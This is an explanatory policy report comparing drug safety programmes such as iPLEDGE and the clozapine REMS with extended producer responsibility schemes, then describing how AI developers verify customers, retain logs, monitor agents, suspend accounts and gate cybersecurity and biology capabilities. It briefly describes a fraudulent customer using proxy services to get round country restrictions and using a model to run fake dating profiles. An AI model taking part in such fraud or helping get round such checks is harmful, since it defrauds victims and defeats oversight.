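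The registry shows fairly clearly that a pregnancy test can keep a patient who is already pregnant from starting the drug, but can only shorten the exposure if she conceives during treatment. Abroms and colleagues cite an estimate that 13% of exposed pregnancies under the sticker programme had begun before treatment. Under iPLEDGE the share was 5% to 9%, so testing apparently prevented more of these cases. But between 62% and 72% of the iPLEDGE patients who became pregnant conceived while taking the drug. The median exposure was 16 or 17 days, about what one would expect from monthly testing. Doctors' usual explanations were that the patient had not used two methods of contraception, had not remained abstinent, or had used contraception that failed. In 2011 the chair of the FDA's advisory meeting suggested that the programme might have "maximized our ability to control people".

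Compliance was also higher when the next supply depended on it. Pharmacists almost never dispensed without an authorisation number. After the last dose, patients need no more capsules but must still take two more pregnancy tests, and 80% did not complete them. Most knew the rule, since 83% answered a question about it correctly. In the same period, 16 of the 184 reported pregnancies began within 30 days of stopping the drug.

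The registry cannot show how many children isotretinoin has injured since iPLEDGE began, because at least a third of patients drop out of contact. Since 2006 it has recorded about 2,720 pregnancy outcomes, of which 1,263 were elective terminations, 919 were lost to follow-up and only 124 were live births. By 2023 the FDA's reviewers doubted that collecting pregnancy outcomes was still worthwhile, since the drug's effects on a fetus were already well known.

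### The price of a 19-day wait

The 19-day lockout for patients who missed their first seven-day collection window is the only rule in either programme whose burden and benefit can both be counted. According to Epps and colleagues' 2023 slides, the lockout applied 173,311 times between March 2017 and September 2022, counting a patient twice if she missed the window in two courses of treatment. Over the same period, the programme learned of at least 12 pregnancies discovered during the wait.

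That works out to about 14,400 delays for each pregnancy found. The first window took up seven of the 19 days, so each delay added at least 12 days, or about 470 patient-years of waiting for acne treatment per pregnancy found.

Whether this was excessive depends on how much weight one gives to preventing an exposed pregnancy. Epps cites a study from the 1980s that followed 36 exposed pregnancies and found that 14% ended in a malformed infant and 22% in miscarriage. At those rates, the 12 pregnancies would have produced one or two malformed infants, or about one for every 100,000 delays. This estimate is rough because the sample is tiny and many patients choose termination. Some people would still accept 14,400 short delays to prevent one exposed pregnancy and spare a family the choice of whether to end it.

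A better objection is that an immediate second test would have found some of those 12 pregnancies without the wait, because a pregnancy too recent to show up on the first test may show up a week or two later. The lockout's benefit was limited to the pregnancies that an immediate test would have missed, which were fewer than 12. In November 2023 the FDA decided to replace the lockout with an immediate test, a change it approved in 2026.

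The rest of the programme's burden is harder to measure. In the nine months to December 2021, the system authorised 1.83 million prescriptions and issued 2.93 million refusals. The refusal count overstates the burden because the system counts each missing requirement and each repeated attempt separately, and a pharmacist might clear a refusal the same day. The most common reason for refusal was that the patient had not yet answered the monthly questions. Among patients who cannot become pregnant, between 72% and 78% of refusals in the year to February 2023 occurred because a doctor had not recorded a counselling session about a risk that did not apply to them. In iPLEDGE's first months, even men had to collect their capsules within seven days or wait another 23, a rule that the manufacturers removed in October 2006.

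These burdens fell more heavily on patients who could become pregnant, who received about half the prescriptions but 72% of the refusals. Extra visits and tests cost them more money. They also lost more treatment when the new system failed in December 2021, because a patient whose seven days ran out while she could not log in had to test again. Overall use still grew under the programme, from about 1 million isotretinoin prescriptions dispensed by US pharmacies in 2013 to 2 million in 2022.

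Home pregnancy testing has the opposite problem, since the rule is easy to follow but also easy to evade. During the pandemic, researchers at one large institution checked 89 isotretinoin patients who tested at home and found that 15.7% had falsified a result. Some sent stock images from the internet, and others reused or edited their own photographs. With only 89 patients, the true rate at that institution could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 25%. Nobody knows whether the falsifiers were more likely to become pregnant. In the 2021 period, 66 of the 184 pregnant patients reported using a home test, but iPLEDGE did not record how many other patients had used one. The FDA's reviewers recommended ending home tests for that reason, but the agency later decided to allow them with safeguards.

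### What clozapine patients risked, and what they lost

The clozapine programme was meant to prevent severe neutropenia, a neutrophil count below 500 per microlitre of blood. In the trials before the US launch, 15 of 1,743 patients developed it, and the first label gave an estimated one-year risk of 1.3% based on those cases. Of 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, 35% were fatal.

Later estimates are lower. A 1993 study found a risk of 0.8% in the first year. The largest recent study, by the FDA (2024) with the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), followed 6,488 veterans who started clozapine between 1999 and 2023 and found a risk of 0.42%. Reviewers of the medical records found one death that the drug had definitely caused through severe neutropenia, and a second to which it might have contributed.

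The risk of severe neutropenia from clozapine is highest in the first months of treatment. In data that the manufacturer Novartis submitted in 1997, covering almost 97,000 US patients, the rate peaked at 29 cases per 1,000 patient-years in the third month and fell to 0.7 between six months and two years. After three and a half years it was 0.2, still some 30 to 70 times the rate in the general population. A Japanese national study, *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan*, likewise found that the rate among patients new to the drug was about a seventieth as high in their third year as in their first. Novartis pointed out that two other drugs, ticlopidine and sulfasalazine, caused severe neutropenia about as often as clozapine would if all testing stopped after six months, and neither required blood tests. The FDA's advisers voted in 1997 to make tests optional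 after a year, but the agency did not adopt the idea.

In 2024 the FDA considered whether the risk had changed and whether doctors would do the blood tests without a programme that required them to. It concluded that the risk had not changed, since the lower recent figures might not apply to all patients, and that regular testing was still necessary.

The FDA's briefing document for its advisers gave mixed evidence on whether clozapine patients got their required blood tests. Prescribers who took part in the programme reported high compliance, but insurance claims showed less testing. Weekly testing would mean about four tests a month, but new patients had a median of 2.1 a month in the first six months in a study with Harvard researchers, and 3.1 in the FDA's own Sentinel database. In Sentinel, no more than 10% of treatment episodes matched the recommended schedule exactly, and only about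 63% of patients had a test in the month before they started. Compliance was better at the VA, where about 72% of patients who stayed on clozapine for six months had at least 21 of the 26 tests due.

The FDA's most influential argument was that very few patients died even though they had fewer tests than the label recommends. But deaths may be rare partly because the tests that patients did have caught the problem early. The best outcomes in the re-evaluation also came from a health system with its own programme, the VA, whose clozapine registry supplied the study's data. The findings show that deaths can be rare when testing is imperfect, but not how many patients would die if testing became much rarer.

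The programme harmed patients who went without the drug. About 148,000 people in the United States collected clozapine from an outpatient pharmacy in 2023, while an estimated 814,000 to 1.2 million have schizophrenia that other drugs do not relieve, for which clozapine is the only approved drug. Clozapine also reduces suicidal behaviour. In a trial of 956 patients at high risk of suicide, 24% of those on clozapine attempted suicide or were hospitalised because of an imminent risk of it within two years, compared with 32% of those on olanzapine, another antipsychotic. Treating 12 or 13 patients with clozapine instead of olanzapine therefore kept about one of them from either outcome, a much larger effect than one or two neutropenia deaths among 6,488 veterans.

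How much treatment the programme blocked is less certain. The FDA's briefing document stated that full enforcement could have withheld or delayed clozapine for over 45,000 patients a year, but the FDA (2024) withdrew this figure in an erratum. The corrected statement is that 64,208 patients obtained clozapine through exceptions, which let a pharmacist dispense although the patient had not met every condition, over the two latest assessment periods, about two and a half years in total. These patients all received the drug. They might have faced an interruption under strict enforcement, although doctors would have completed the paperwork in time for some of them.

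Some doctors would avoid clozapine even without the programme, because the drug can also cause seizures, inflammation of the heart muscle and dangerous constipation, and it needs careful dosing. Many people of African or Middle Eastern descent naturally have lower neutrophil counts without any greater risk of infection, but the FDA did not create separate thresholds for them until 2015. Before then, the blood-count rule unfairly prevented many African Americans from starting clozapine or made them stop taking it.

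### The vote to end the clozapine programme

On 19 November 2024, 29 speakers addressed the FDA's advisers. Psychiatric News (2025) reports that prescribers and patient groups described treatment interruptions that were sometimes life-threatening. The advisers then voted 14 to 1 that doctors need not document blood counts in the programme and pharmacists need not verify them, and by the same margin that the programme need not educate prescribers about the risk.

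According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), most members thought the programme created barriers to treatment without adding much safety. Members noted that doctors already monitor patients on other dangerous drugs, such as cancer medicines, without a REMS. Some accepted that a few patients would miss tests but thought untreated schizophrenia was more dangerous. Several also argued that the programme's focus on neutropenia could distract prescribers from clozapine's other risks.

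There were reasonable arguments for keeping part of the programme. The adviser who voted to keep the blood-count rules suggested limiting them to the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest, with an exception for any patient who would otherwise go without the drug. The adviser who voted to keep the education requirement would have dropped everything else. Some members of the majority were also unsure how much nurse practitioners and physician assistants know about neutropenia, because the FDA's studies had not included them.

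The 18-week proposal fits the evidence on risk better than lifelong reporting or no programme. Its practical weakness is that the shared system had never enforced a current blood count. The agency concluded that it could not tell how much the programme contributed to testing, that medical training now covers the risk, and that the label was enough.

The first study of what happened next, *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026), measures clozapine use in the records of 201,335 US adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder from January 2024 to May 2026. Before the FDA's announcement in February 2025, doctors started an average of 9.9 new patients on clozapine per 10,000 person-months. Afterwards the rate climbed gradually, averaging 15.0 and reaching 26.5 by April 2026. The share of patients on the drug rose from 6% to 7%.

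The rate rose after deregulation even though the number of new clozapine patients fell from 154 a month to 140, because the pool of patients in the database who had never taken clozapine shrank by roughly two-fifths. If the people who disappeared from the records were mostly those least likely to need clozapine, the rate would have risen without any change in doctors' behaviour. The study had no comparison group to rule this out. It also did not measure neutropenia or deaths, so it cannot show whether patients are less safe. Preusch and colleagues conclude that barriers other than the programme still limit use, and mention a survey of 155 psychiatric nurses who can prescribe, only about a fifth of whom expected to prescribe clozapine after the change.

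### Other drugs

Few other programmes have better evidence. In 2013 the inspector general of the US health department reviewed 49 of them and reported that the FDA had judged only seven to have met all their goals. Nearly half of the manufacturers' assessments lacked information the FDA had requested. The inspector general concluded that the FDA could not reliably tell whether the programmes worked.

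The clearest failure concerned fast-acting fentanyl, sold as lozenges, tablets and sprays for sudden cancer pain. A normal dose can kill a patient whose body is not already used to opioids. From 2012 the FDA required prescribers, pharmacies and patients to enrol, and doctor and patient had to sign an agreement that covered this risk. In 2019 researchers at Johns Hopkins University published an analysis of the programme's assessments, which they had obtained under freedom-of-information law. Insurance claims suggested that between a third and just over half of the patients were not opioid-tolerant. The programme did not require evidence of tolerance before the pharmacist dispensed the drug, whereas iPLEDGE requires a pregnancy test. In December 2020 the FDA added a requirement to document tolerance with each prescription.

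A lighter programme for long-acting opioids, also from 2012, made manufacturers pay for optional training for doctors. In 2020 the inspector general found that the FDA still could not show whether its opioid programmes had reduced misuse.

The case for a programme is much stronger with thalidomide. The drug was sold as a sedative in the late 1950s and caused severe malformations in some 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, on condition that every patient, prescriber and pharmacy enrol in a safety programme and that patients who could become pregnant take regular pregnancy tests. Doctors later used it widely for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Recorded exposures in pregnancy have been very rare, though partly because most myeloma patients are past childbearing age, whereas isotretinoin patients are mostly in their teens and twenties. Few regulators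 would have allowed thalidomide back on the market without a programme, so the programme's benefits include the treatment it made possible.

Restricted distribution can also block or delay generic versions of a drug, a cost that none of the safety assessments measure. To win approval, a generic manufacturer must test its copy against the original, so it must buy samples. A company whose drug has restricted distribution can refuse to sell them and cite safety as the reason. In 2014 the generic manufacturer Mylan sued Celgene, which made thalidomide and the related cancer drug lenalidomide, alleging that it had used its safety programmes to refuse samples. The 2007 act that created the REMS already forbade companies to use a programme's restrictions to block or delay a generic, but it gave generic manufacturers no easy way to enforce this.

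Since the CREATES Act of December 2019, a generic company can sue a manufacturer that will not sell it enough samples on commercially reasonable terms, and a court can order the sale and impose a financial penalty. If the drug is under a restricted programme, the generic company must first obtain the FDA's authorisation, which depends on its precautions for handling the drug safely. The act also made it easier for the FDA to let a generic manufacturer run a separate, comparable programme when the two manufacturers cannot agree on a shared one.

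## What does extended producer responsibility require, and does it work?

Extended producer responsibility (EPR) makes producers cover the cost of disposing of their products, which local authorities traditionally bore. A producer may still sell to anybody, whereas the makers of isotretinoin have to block some sales. Without EPR, a company that switched to a bottle nobody could recycle might save money on each one while taxpayers paid to bury them.

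Thomas Lindhqvist, a Swedish environmental researcher, proposed extended producer responsibility in a 1990 report to Sweden's environment ministry. His *Extended Producer Responsibility in Cleaner Production* (2000) describes five forms that a producer's responsibility can take.

- Liability: the producer answers for proven environmental damage from its product.
- Economic responsibility: the producer covers all or part of the cost of collection, recycling and disposal, directly or through a fee.
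- Physical responsibility: the producer helps to handle the discarded products.
- Informative responsibility: the producer has to supply information about the product's environmental properties.
- Ownership: the producer keeps title to the product for its whole life, and so remains tied to its problems.

Most schemes today impose economic responsibility, sometimes with physical duties attached. Producers rarely keep ownership of bottles and fridges, but developers normally keep ownership of hosted AI models because the customer never receives the model. Lindhqvist expected full responsibility to push manufacturers towards selling what a product does instead of the product itself, which developers of hosted AI models already do without any such law.

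Lindhqvist's main aim was prevention. A manufacturer that pays for disposal has a reason to design products that are cheaper to dispose of, but only if doing so lowers its own bill.

### How a scheme works

Suppose a company sells shampoo in plastic bottles. A typical mandatory scheme would involve it as follows.

1. The law decides who counts as the producer. According to the OECD's *Extended Producer Responsibility* (2024), it is usually the company that places the product on the market, such as the brand owner, a retailer or an importer. The factory that moulded the bottle normally owes nothing.
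2. The company registers and reports how many kilograms of each material it has sold.
3. It joins a collective organisation, which the industry calls a producer responsibility organisation, and pays a fee on those kilograms. It could arrange its own collection, but few companies sell enough to make that worthwhile.
4. The organisation either reimburses the public authorities that collect the waste or hires contractors to do it.
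5. The government sets targets for collection, recycling or reuse. France can now penalise organisations that miss theirs, according to CIFREP, the country's EPR commission.
6. Waste companies keep records of what enters and leaves their plants, and outside auditors check the organisation's accounts.
7. In newer schemes, the organisation charges less for designs that are easier to recycle and more for those that are harder. This is "eco-modulation".

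Producers form collective organisations because sharing one fleet of lorries is cheaper than running fifty, but sharing costs weakens the incentive that Lindhqvist wanted. If an organisation divides its costs by weight, and a company with 5% of the market redesigns its bottle in a way that saves €100,000 a year in sorting, that company's fee falls by only €5,000 and its competitors get the other €95,000.

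### What a fee rewards

Say the shampoo bottle weighs 30 grams and has a printed plastic sleeve that confuses sorting machines. A plain bottle of the same weight would be easy to recycle but would cost 0.30 cents more to make. The fee is €0.80 per kilogram, or 2.40 cents a bottle. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Fee rule | Sleeved bottle | Plain bottle | Fee saved by switching | Does switching pay? |
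|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.40 cents | 2.40 cents | 0 | No |
| 5% more or less, depending on design | 2.52 cents | 2.28 cents | 0.24 cents | No |
| 20% more or less, depending on design | 2.88 cents | 1.92 cents | 0.96 cents | Yes |

On 10 million bottles a year, the company pays €240,000 under the flat fee and is €30,000 better off keeping the sleeve. A 5% fee adjustment encourages switching but is too small to change the company's choice. At 20%, switching earns the company a net €66,000.

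The flat fee does reward a lighter bottle. Cutting the weight from 30 to 25 grams saves 0.40 cents, even if the thinner bottle needs a mix of plastics that no recycler will accept.

### Collection and funding

EPR has worked best at collecting waste and paying for it. The OECD credits it with more separate collection, higher recycling rates and a dedicated source of money, though it wrote that assessment with a partnership that exists to promote EPR. In France, producers' fees rose from €1.9 billion in 2022 to €2.3 billion in 2024. In a 2025 report, the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, said it expects them to reach €8 billion in 2029, but it also called the French model fragile and described a run of recent crises.

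Under the EU's extended producer responsibility scheme for electronics, collection of electronic waste rose by about 65% between 2012 and 2021, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025). But 24 of the 27 member states missed their collection targets, and the Commission opened proceedings against all of them. About 46% of the waste was not collected separately. Exporters shipped some of it abroad illegally, people threw some in with scrap metal, and the rest is unaccounted for. Producers' fees also did not cover municipalities' full collection costs.

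It is hard to say how much of the 65% is due to EPR. Sales of electronics grew over the same period, and no similar group of countries went without the rules. Comparing schemes does not help much either. Waste Dive, a trade publication, reports that the US research foundation EREF found programmes too different in their materials and recycling systems to compare easily. The evidence for making schemes compulsory is stronger. South Africa's voluntary efforts raised little money and covered few products, and the country replaced them with a mandatory scheme in 2021.

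### Product design

EPR's incentive for greener design has mostly failed. Lifset and colleagues (2023), in *Restoring the incentives for eco-design in extended producer responsibility*, write that it has "largely been muted or undetectable", and blame the way fees have evolved. An OECD review from 2014 concluded that EPR contributes to greener design but seldom triggers it. *EPR for Packaging* (2022), a review in the US congressional record, found no evidence that EPR had led companies to use more recycled content. Companies do seem to have made packaging slightly lighter, as one would expect when fees are based on weight.

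The best evidence on whether modulated fees would do better comes from an experiment. Erdmann and Walkowitz (2025), in *Testing Eco-Modulation Policy Incentives*, asked 377 industry professionals to act as managers and choose a product's weight, from 1 to 3 kilograms, and its environmental design, from grade 1 to grade 3. With no fee, participants earned €12 for choosing the worst design and €8 for choosing the best. They were paid real money, and their choices had a real environmental effect because the researchers bought more carbon certificates when a participant chose a better design. Each participant faced one of five fee rules.

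| Fee rule | Average design grade | Average weight | Average fee collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 2.05 | 1.97 kg | None |
| By weight | 2.01 | 1.66 kg | €2.41 |
| Discount for the best design | 2.72 | 1.97 kg | €1.57 |
| Surcharge on the other designs | 2.65 | 2.05 kg | €1.70 |
| A separate fee for each grade | 2.60 | 1.98 kg | €1.79 |

The weight fee made products lighter but did not improve their designs. All three modulated fees improved the designs, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The modulated fees raised 26–35% less money than the weight fee, although the better designs would have cost correspondingly less to clean up.

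There are two reasons to expect less from real schemes. The participants were unusually generous, giving up about €2 each on average for a better design even when no fee applied, and a company with shareholders might not do the same. The discount was also large, at 75% of the fee. Erdmann and Walkowitz call their estimates conservative because France and Portugal have adjusted fees by up to 100%. But many countries use 5–30%, and the fee is typically only 1–3% of the product's price, so even doubling it may not persuade a brand to change packaging it likes. *Mettre fin au système pollueurs-décideurs* (2026), a paper by the campaign group Zero Waste France, finds no tangible effect on production and also calls the French bonuses and penalties very small.

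EU law makes larger penalties difficult. Producers' total contributions may not exceed the cost of an efficient waste service, so a collective organisation cannot simply raise its fees until companies change their designs.

### Who escapes the fee, and who ends up paying it

Online sellers are the most persistent free riders. A trader abroad can post a phone charger to a buyer in Germany without registering anywhere, and the Commission found that EU rules had not made all such sellers comply. In response, France has made online marketplaces subject to EPR, since one marketplace is easier to find than thousands of traders. Lindhqvist proposed collecting the money from companies when they sell the product, in case they later vanish or go bankrupt.

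Producers also object to how the collective organisations operate. Reloop's *Reforming EPR through the CE Act* (2026) reports that many do not publish how they calculate costs, and that some give volume discounts or use one material's fees to subsidise another. Oregon requires packaging producers to join and fund such an organisation, and wholesalers there complained of exorbitant fees and went to court. In February 2026 they won a preliminary injunction that stopped the state from enforcing the law against their association's members while the case continued, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

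Buyers probably pay much of the fee, as the Commission acknowledges. That is partly the intention, because Lindhqvist wanted a product's price to include the cost of its disposal. But a one-cent difference between two shampoo bottles is too small for a shopper to notice.

Exports are a larger gap, because a laptop sold in Belgium may become waste in Nigeria, where nobody receives the Belgian fee. Some researchers have proposed "ultimate producer responsibility", under which the producer's duty and the fee would follow the product to wherever it is finally discarded. The OECD says that fees that follow goods across borders remain theoretical because they are so complex.

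### What an AI fund could pay for

EPR already makes producers pay for some accidents and wrongdoing. French producers have to help pay to clear products that other people dump illegally. FEAD wants fees on devices with built-in batteries to go towards fire detection, insurance and emergency response, but it represents European waste companies, which would benefit.

An AI fund could do similar work. It could employ investigators to trace a fraud across several developers' models, or pay to repair widely used software before attackers exploit its faults. It could also compensate victims. The people who bought coins to write to fake dating profiles run by Anthropic's customer, a studio in China, would struggle to sue it, and most could not prove which model had written to them. A fund could compensate them without identifying the model, which is its main advantage over a lawsuit, especially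 for harms spread over many people. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of declining trust in online sources, for which it would be difficult to hold any one company liable. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), people harmed by systems they never used have only indirect and inefficient remedies, so developers have little incentive to prevent such harm.

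The French rule on dumping shows that lawmakers will sometimes charge a producer for a crime that somebody else chose to commit, though doing the same to AI developers may seem unfair. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites economic research that developers can usually avoid harm at the lowest cost. But unlike shampoo bottles, which all become waste, most chatbot conversations harm nobody. If developers passed the fee on, honest customers would pay for harm caused by fraudulent ones.

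### What would the fee measure?

A packaging fee works because a tonne of plastic costs roughly the same to collect whoever sold it. The amount of text an AI model generates is a poor guide to harm, although it is the obvious basis for a similar fee because developers already measure it to bill customers. An honest companion app and a fraudulent one may generate the same amount, and a single answer that helps somebody make a weapon could do more damage than a billion harmless ones. A fee on text would mainly encourage developers to shorten answers, much as a packaging fee encourages companies to make lighter bottles.

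Charging for each case of misuse would be worse, because nobody knows how much misuse there is and the known cases are largely those that developers looked for. Anthropic itself reported the dating scheme, so a fee per case would have charged it for investigating and charged nothing to a developer that never checked. Even waste, which can be weighed, is hard to count. The European Court of Auditors (2025) reports that Belgium's municipal waste figure rose by 76% when the country began to include similar waste from businesses.

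The more workable design is to charge developers a fee based on revenue and adjust it for safeguards that an auditor can check, such as verifying customers and looking for patterns across a whole account. Of the five companies that PIRG's testers approached, only Anthropic asked what they meant to build, so only Anthropic would have received a discount for asking.

The incentive would probably be weak at the fee rates common in waste schemes. With a fee of 2% of revenue, adjusted by 20% either way, the fees of the best and worst developers would differ by 0.8% of revenue. A developer focused on profit would adopt a safeguard only if it cost less than that, including revenue lost from customers who left because of it. A stronger incentive would need a much higher fee or a much larger adjustment. The fee would also have to depend on whether safeguards work, since a developer could otherwise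 earn a discount for asking customers what they are building without checking their answers.

A fund that may collect only enough to cover its current costs, as in the EU's waste schemes, would have no savings to pay for a rare disaster such as the first serious attack. Lindhqvist dealt with uncertain future costs by having producers pay in advance and returning any excess later. AI developers could do the same, but somebody would have to decide how many years without a disaster justify a refund.

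### Free models and foreign developers

A fee on sales raises nothing from a model that anyone can download free. The government could charge the developer once, on release, but a university or small company that earns nothing from the model would have to pay or keep it private. The developer also could not earn a later discount by improving its safeguards, because it cannot change copies people have already downloaded. The government could instead charge the cloud companies that rent out computers to run the model, much as France turned to online marketplaces. That would not cover anyone who runs the model on their own machine.

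Foreign developers could be hard to charge under this scheme, as online sellers are under extended producer responsibility. A country can charge a company that has customers and bank accounts there, but it has much less power over one that publishes weights from abroad. A domestic developer's model can also cause harm abroad. If an American model helps somebody defraud pensioners in Indonesia, a fund that pays only American victims gives the Indonesians nothing, much as the Belgian fee does nothing for the Nigerian town where the laptop ends up.

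### Paying or controlling

Unlike restricted distribution, which can stop a sale, EPR lets the sale go ahead and charges the company. A payment scheme is easier to run for a product with many uses, because nobody has to decide which customers are acceptable. Honest dating apps could carry on, but so could the dating studio. The fee would have helped the studio's victims without stopping it, unless Anthropic had checked its customers more closely to get the discount.

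Paying a fee may also make a company feel it has done its part. In Erdmann and Walkowitz's experiment, people who cared more about nature chose better designs when there was no fee, but that link disappeared when each design grade had its own fee. This was one decision in a laboratory, so it is only weak evidence of how an AI company might behave.

The choice between charging developers and requiring them to refuse requests depends largely on whether money can repair the harm. Money can repay the victim of a scam but cannot do much after an epidemic, so a developer needs to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, as a pharmacist refuses to dispense isotretinoin without an authorisation number. A developer that releases a model's weights openly cannot refuse requests afterwards, but a government could still charge it a fee on the day of release.

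## What can an AI developer control after release?

A developer that hosts its model can refuse any request, but it has to work out which ones to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore verify some customers' identities, keep records of what customers do, and reserve certain capabilities for people they have vetted.

### Rules, identity and location

Every customer accepts a usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits some uses for everyone, sets extra requirements for uses with a higher risk of harming individuals, and gives guidelines for products such as consumer chatbots, products for minors and AI agents.

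The companies do not verify everyone who accepts these terms. Anthropic asks for proof of identity when customers want certain capabilities and during some routine checks, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. An individual shows a passport or another physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. According to its *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI asks for much the same before it unlocks some products and models, and may compare a company's details with official business or tax records.

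OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to come back under a new name after a ban. But an applicant who fails the check keeps the access they already had. OpenAI requires verification for particular capabilities, so someone who wants only an ordinary model may never have to prove who they are.

Both companies also restrict access by country. OpenAI accepts identity documents only from countries it supports, and Anthropic may ban accounts opened from unsupported locations. The China-based dating studio got around such rules by using proxy services.

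### One customer, from sign-up to suspension

Suppose a small company sells a biology revision app that uses an OpenAI model through the API. The extra checks OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 for dangerous biology and chemistry requests could affect the company.

1. The company opens an account, enters a payment card and accepts OpenAI's policies.
2. It attaches a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stands for one student and does not reveal the student's name or email address. OpenAI recommends these codes but does not require them.
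3. A student asks something that OpenAI's automatic filter rates as high-risk. OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs more checks. If the request passes, the answer appears late. If it fails, no answer appears.
4. If OpenAI is highly confident that the student has broken its rules, it blocks the student's code, and every later request with that code produces an error. OpenAI cannot currently unblock a single code, and it relies on the company to stop the student from opening a second account.
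5. If risky requests keep coming from the app, OpenAI returns errors and emails a warning to the company.
6. If they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the company's access to the model. Every student then loses the feature, including those who only wanted help with photosynthesis.
7. The company can appeal. OpenAI asks for its organisation ID and an explanation of the activity, and does not promise to restore the account.

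The codes protect the company as much as the public, because OpenAI can remove one student and leave the rest alone. They help much less when the business customer is the wrongdoer. In the dating scheme, a code would have identified the victim, who was the person on the other side of each conversation.

OpenAI handles risky cybersecurity requests a little differently. It may suspend access temporarily while it reviews the activity, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. If the customer sends codes, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after a human review and warnings. Without codes, it may suspend the whole organisation. It acknowledges that the filters sometimes flag legitimate security research. After a run of risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily check everything on an account, including questions unrelated to security or biology.

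Anthropic also warns users and suspends or bans their accounts. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, too many for a person to review each one first. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, about 3.5%, and won 42,000 of those appeals, roughly one in ten. The low appeal rate is only weak evidence that most bans were correct, because people who open accounts in bulk would not bother to appeal and some honest users probably went elsewhere.

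A banned customer can also move to another developer. Anthropic warned other developers about the dating studio, but a developer that gets no such warning has to identify the customer on its own.

### Thirty days of records

The filter in the revision app checks one request at a time, so it misses misuse that is only visible across many requests. An espionage campaign, for example, may consist of hundreds of requests that each look like ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. For its most capable models, Anthropic now keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, including those of business customers that had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. It then deletes them unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

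Records also make human review possible. By default, no Anthropic employee can read a business customer's stored conversations. If the automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each time they do, an entry is added to a log they cannot alter.

Monitoring a model that acts on its own is harder, since the developer may need to interrupt a task already under way. OpenAI monitors some agents for signs of misbehaviour, but its response depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. It can stop the agent on some connections but only alert the customer on others. This monitoring does not cover every connection, although other safety checks still apply to those it leaves out.

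### Restricted access for security work

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to the general public with additional safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and biology, and supplies Mythos only to approved customers. Anthropic can therefore tighten or loosen the restrictions on the model's behavior for one customer without any new training.

Anthropic released Mythos in stages. In April 2026 it gave an early version to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that this gave them time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a comparable model. In October the company opened Mythos to a wider group through its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers.

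| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that a weakness is real | Attacking systems with the owner's permission, and writing code that exploits a weakness | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations that do offensive testing | Organisations with authority to test such systems |
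| Most users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer | None, because Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government |

Suppose companies hire a six-person firm to break into their networks and report what it finds. To get Red Team Access without a recognised industry accreditation, the firm would need to have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, employ at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference with confidential details removed. It would also have to confirm that it does background checks, uses phishing-resistant logins and lets staff work only on devices it controls. These conditions guard against thieves and dishonest employees as well as dishonest firms.

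Approval at this stage covers only the firm's own systems. To test clients' systems, the firm needs a second approval, and the client may receive only a finished report that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet take applications for products that let clients send requests to the model directly. If the firm serves clients without approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme. iPLEDGE similarly prohibits pharmacies from lending each other isotretinoin.

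No tier permits extortion, election interference, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, mass destruction of data, or physical damage. Biology safeguards also stay in place, because evidence that a firm can be trusted with computer networks is not evidence that it can be trusted with pathogens.

Anthropic also weighs where an applicant operates and whom it serves. It may turn down an organisation that mainly works for military, intelligence or police customers, or one in a country where somebody could force it to hand over its access. A drug programme has no equivalent check on patients.

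OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue if they are at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on certain general models, but the newest, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their ordinary safeguards. Daybreak Red, for organisations, also reduces refusals on the newest general models and unlocks GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model for security specialists. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework, needs further approval, and customers can reach it through the API only from network addresses they have registered.

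Daybreak is off until the customer turns it on for a particular user or project. An organisation with a security team and a public chatbot can therefore turn it on for the security team only, and OpenAI forbids using it for the chatbot. A large contract does not guarantee approval.

Both companies can change the terms for customers they have already approved. Individual Daybreak users had until 1 October 2026 to add a physical security key or lose their access. From 15 December, Defense Access customers may no longer use long-lived API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the model. OpenAI will withdraw GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, and has told customers to move to a newer model before then.

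### Restricted access for biology

OpenAI has separate programmes for life scientists. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms for using its general models. An organisation must apply, and its research purpose must fit its institutional mission. Approved work can include vaccine and drug development, public health, genomics and supervised teaching, but the organisation may use the access only for what it described in its application.

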